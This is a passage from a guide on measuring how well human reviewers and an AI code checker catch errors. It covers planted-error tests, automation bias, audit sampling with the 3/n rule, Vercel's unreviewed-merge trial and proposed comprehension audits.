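The checker could have added 4.5 to the reviewers' d′² but added only 1.3. This may be because reviewers and the checker miss the same errors, or because reviewers defer to the checker. Some information is also lost if the checker gives only a pass or fail and not how sure it is. To check for deference, the team can look only at the errors the checker missed. If reviewers found half of these without AI but a quarter after seeing an approval, they were deferring. At this test size, each d′² has a standard error of about 0.8 or more, so the team should act only on large differences.

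Gan and Gan also recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases from current work. A fall in its d′ can expose a silent failure, for instance after the code changes in ways the checker handles badly. The team would then know it must draw on its reserve of human skill.

### Sampling what nobody read

Planted errors test the people who read changes, but about 600 of the invented team's changes merge unread each week. To learn about those, the team needs an audit sample, a random selection of unread changes that someone later examines closely.

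In legal discovery, lawyers use an elusion test to check the documents nobody read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Reviewers draw a random sample of these documents and count the relevant ones. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* explains that the test is popular partly because other measures require reading very large samples when relevant documents are rare.

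American courts have required elusion tests. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes *City of Rockford*, a 2018 case in which the discovery plan included the test even though the parties were using ordinary keyword searches. In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, summarised by the law firm Sidley, the sample covered documents that the search had not found and documents that people had read and rejected. A review team can do the same by auditing some of the changes that a person approved.

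The elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, can be low even when reviewers miss a large share of the relevant documents. If 0.5% of a million discarded documents are relevant, reviewers have missed 5,000. If they found only 5,000 others, they caught half of the relevant documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well.

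An audit also has to draw on more evidence than the original check did. Every month, American states audit a random sample of households that receive food assistance. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that the auditors re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information. If someone has not disclosed paid work, the file may contain no sign of it, and neither an AI checker nor a second reader would find the error there. Similarly, an auditor who only reread the deletion job's code might well approve it again. The auditor should also examine which accounts the job deleted and consult somebody who knows the old rules.

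### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an audit finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand put the question behind this rule in the title of a 1983 medical article: "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

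For the invented team, auditing 20 unread changes a week takes ten hours a week and covers 260 changes in a quarter. If all 260 are sound, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/260, or about 1.2%. There could still be about seven serious errors a week among the 600 unread changes, although the team believes there are two. If the team is right, it has a 42% chance of finding no errors in the quarter. To show that the rate is no higher than two in 600, it would have to audit 900 changes without finding an error, which would take 45 weeks.

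The 3/n rule also assumes that auditors find every error in the changes they examine. If they find only 80%, the bound rises to 3/(260 × 0.8), or 1.4%. If they catch every error and find one in 260 changes, the bound is about 4.7/260, or 1.8%. A quarter's audit can therefore show that a clearing rule is badly wrong, but not that it is safe. The team can learn more from the same ten hours by sampling more heavily from the unread changes it worries about most, as long as it calculates a separate rate for them.

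The team should fix the sample size in advance. Lewis and colleagues describe "accept on zero" tests, in which lawyers stop reviewing if a sample of unread documents contains nothing relevant, and otherwise continue and test again later. Repeating a test until it passes makes it more likely to pass by luck. If 0.5% of unread changes are faulty, a sample of 260 has a 27% chance of containing none of them. Someone who draws three such samples has a 61% chance that at least one contains no faulty changes.

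### Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes

In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web-hosting company Vercel describes a trial of merging code changes that no person had reviewed. A language model labelled each change to one large codebase as high or low risk. Changes to payments, security, data integrity and similar areas counted as high-risk and still needed a person's approval. Low-risk changes, such as styling and documentation, could merge without it. At first, Vercel didn't show engineers the labels. It then showed them, and only later used the labels to decide which changes needed review. Vercel had decided beforehand to end the trial if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against it.

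During the trial, 671 low-risk changes merged without review, and Vercel reverted none of them. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.45% on the revert rate. Vercel used a slightly more cautious formula and reports 0.6%.

That bound applies only to reverts, and a serious error may not lead to one. Engineers often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and other faults do harm only later or go unnoticed. If only one serious error in ten led to a revert during the trial, the result would be compatible with a serious-error rate of up to 4.5%. The faulty deletion job could run for months without a revert, because it would produce no error message and the missing accounts might not matter until a court asked for them.

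Vercel compared these 671 unreviewed changes with 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, two of which it reverted, and concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference. But engineers could request a review, and may have done so for the trickier changes. Even if the two groups were equally risky and review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five. The trial therefore can't show whether reviewing these changes was useful. Closely reading a random 100 of the unreviewed changes would have given better evidence about hidden errors, though finding none would only have put the error rate below 3%.

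The one rollback that involved an incident came from a change the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved. Although this is only one case, it is a good reason to test the people who read the risky changes as well as audit the rest.

### Asking people to explain their work

A team can do well on these tests while its members gradually stop understanding the product. Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to detect this at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors, ideally from outside the company, would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new training method, which might include hundreds of pull requests. They would call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people could use AI to find and display material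 but not to answer. Between them, they would have to be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work.

| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind the work |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | Why an AI model behaves as it does internally, which nobody in the field can fully explain |

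The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release, even for internal use, of every system that depends on the work until the people responsible could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to roll back affected releases. Individuals would not be disciplined, partly so that they would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

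The arithmetic behind the 3/n rule also gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues cite the decline in review comments on open-source AI projects as evidence that the problem is growing. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The researchers call the decline suggestive and treat such measures as a way to choose what to audit, not as proof that people have stopped understanding the code.

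No company has tried the proposed comprehension audits, and their grading criteria are untested. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not block anything. People might cram for the audits, and auditors who depend on the company for income might grade it leniently. A reviewer could also understand a change and still miss its errors. The reviewer of the deletion job could explain every line of the new code without knowing about the legal hold. To reveal that gap, an auditor would have to ask why the old job skipped some accounts.

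The invented team could try a smaller version. Each week, it would choose one merged change at random and give the author and reviewer half an hour to explain it without AI. They would say what the change does, which rules it removed, how it could fail and how anyone would notice the failure. If a fifth of the team's changes would fail this test, the 13 sessions in a quarter would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one.

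### Warning signs and what to change

Each sign in the table can have other causes, so the team should look at a few individual cases before it moves any work.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Change in the division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss most planted errors of one class, with or without AI | They lack the skill, or people can't easily find such errors by reading | Give that class more practice hours; if results don't improve, protect against it with a test or a delay before release |
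| Reviewers find errors unaided but miss them after seeing the AI's approval | Automation bias | Hold back the AI's findings for that class until reviewers have recorded a judgement |
| Detection and false alarms both fall, while d′ stays the same | Errors have become rarer, so reviewers object less readily | Send reviewers riskier changes and tell them to accept more false alarms |
| Reviewers do well in the separate test but miss planted errors in the weekly queue | Rare errors, haste or fatigue | Cap the queue, shorten sessions and concentrate reading on risky changes |
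| Reviewers find nearly every planted error | The errors are too easy or look artificial | None until reviewers have taken a harder test |
| The checker's d′ falls on new cases | A new model, or code it handles badly | Have people read the affected classes and repeat the map of what the checker misses |
| An audit finds a serious error in an unread change | The clearing rule is too broad | Have people read that kind of change again, and check similar ones that have already merged |
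| Approvals without comments rise while detailed reviews stay level | More changes than reviewers can read properly | Clear another low-risk class or add reviewers |
| Neither author nor reviewer can explain a merged change | The change was too large, or they relied on the AI's explanation | Return large changes for splitting, and require a person to explain each risky change before it merges |
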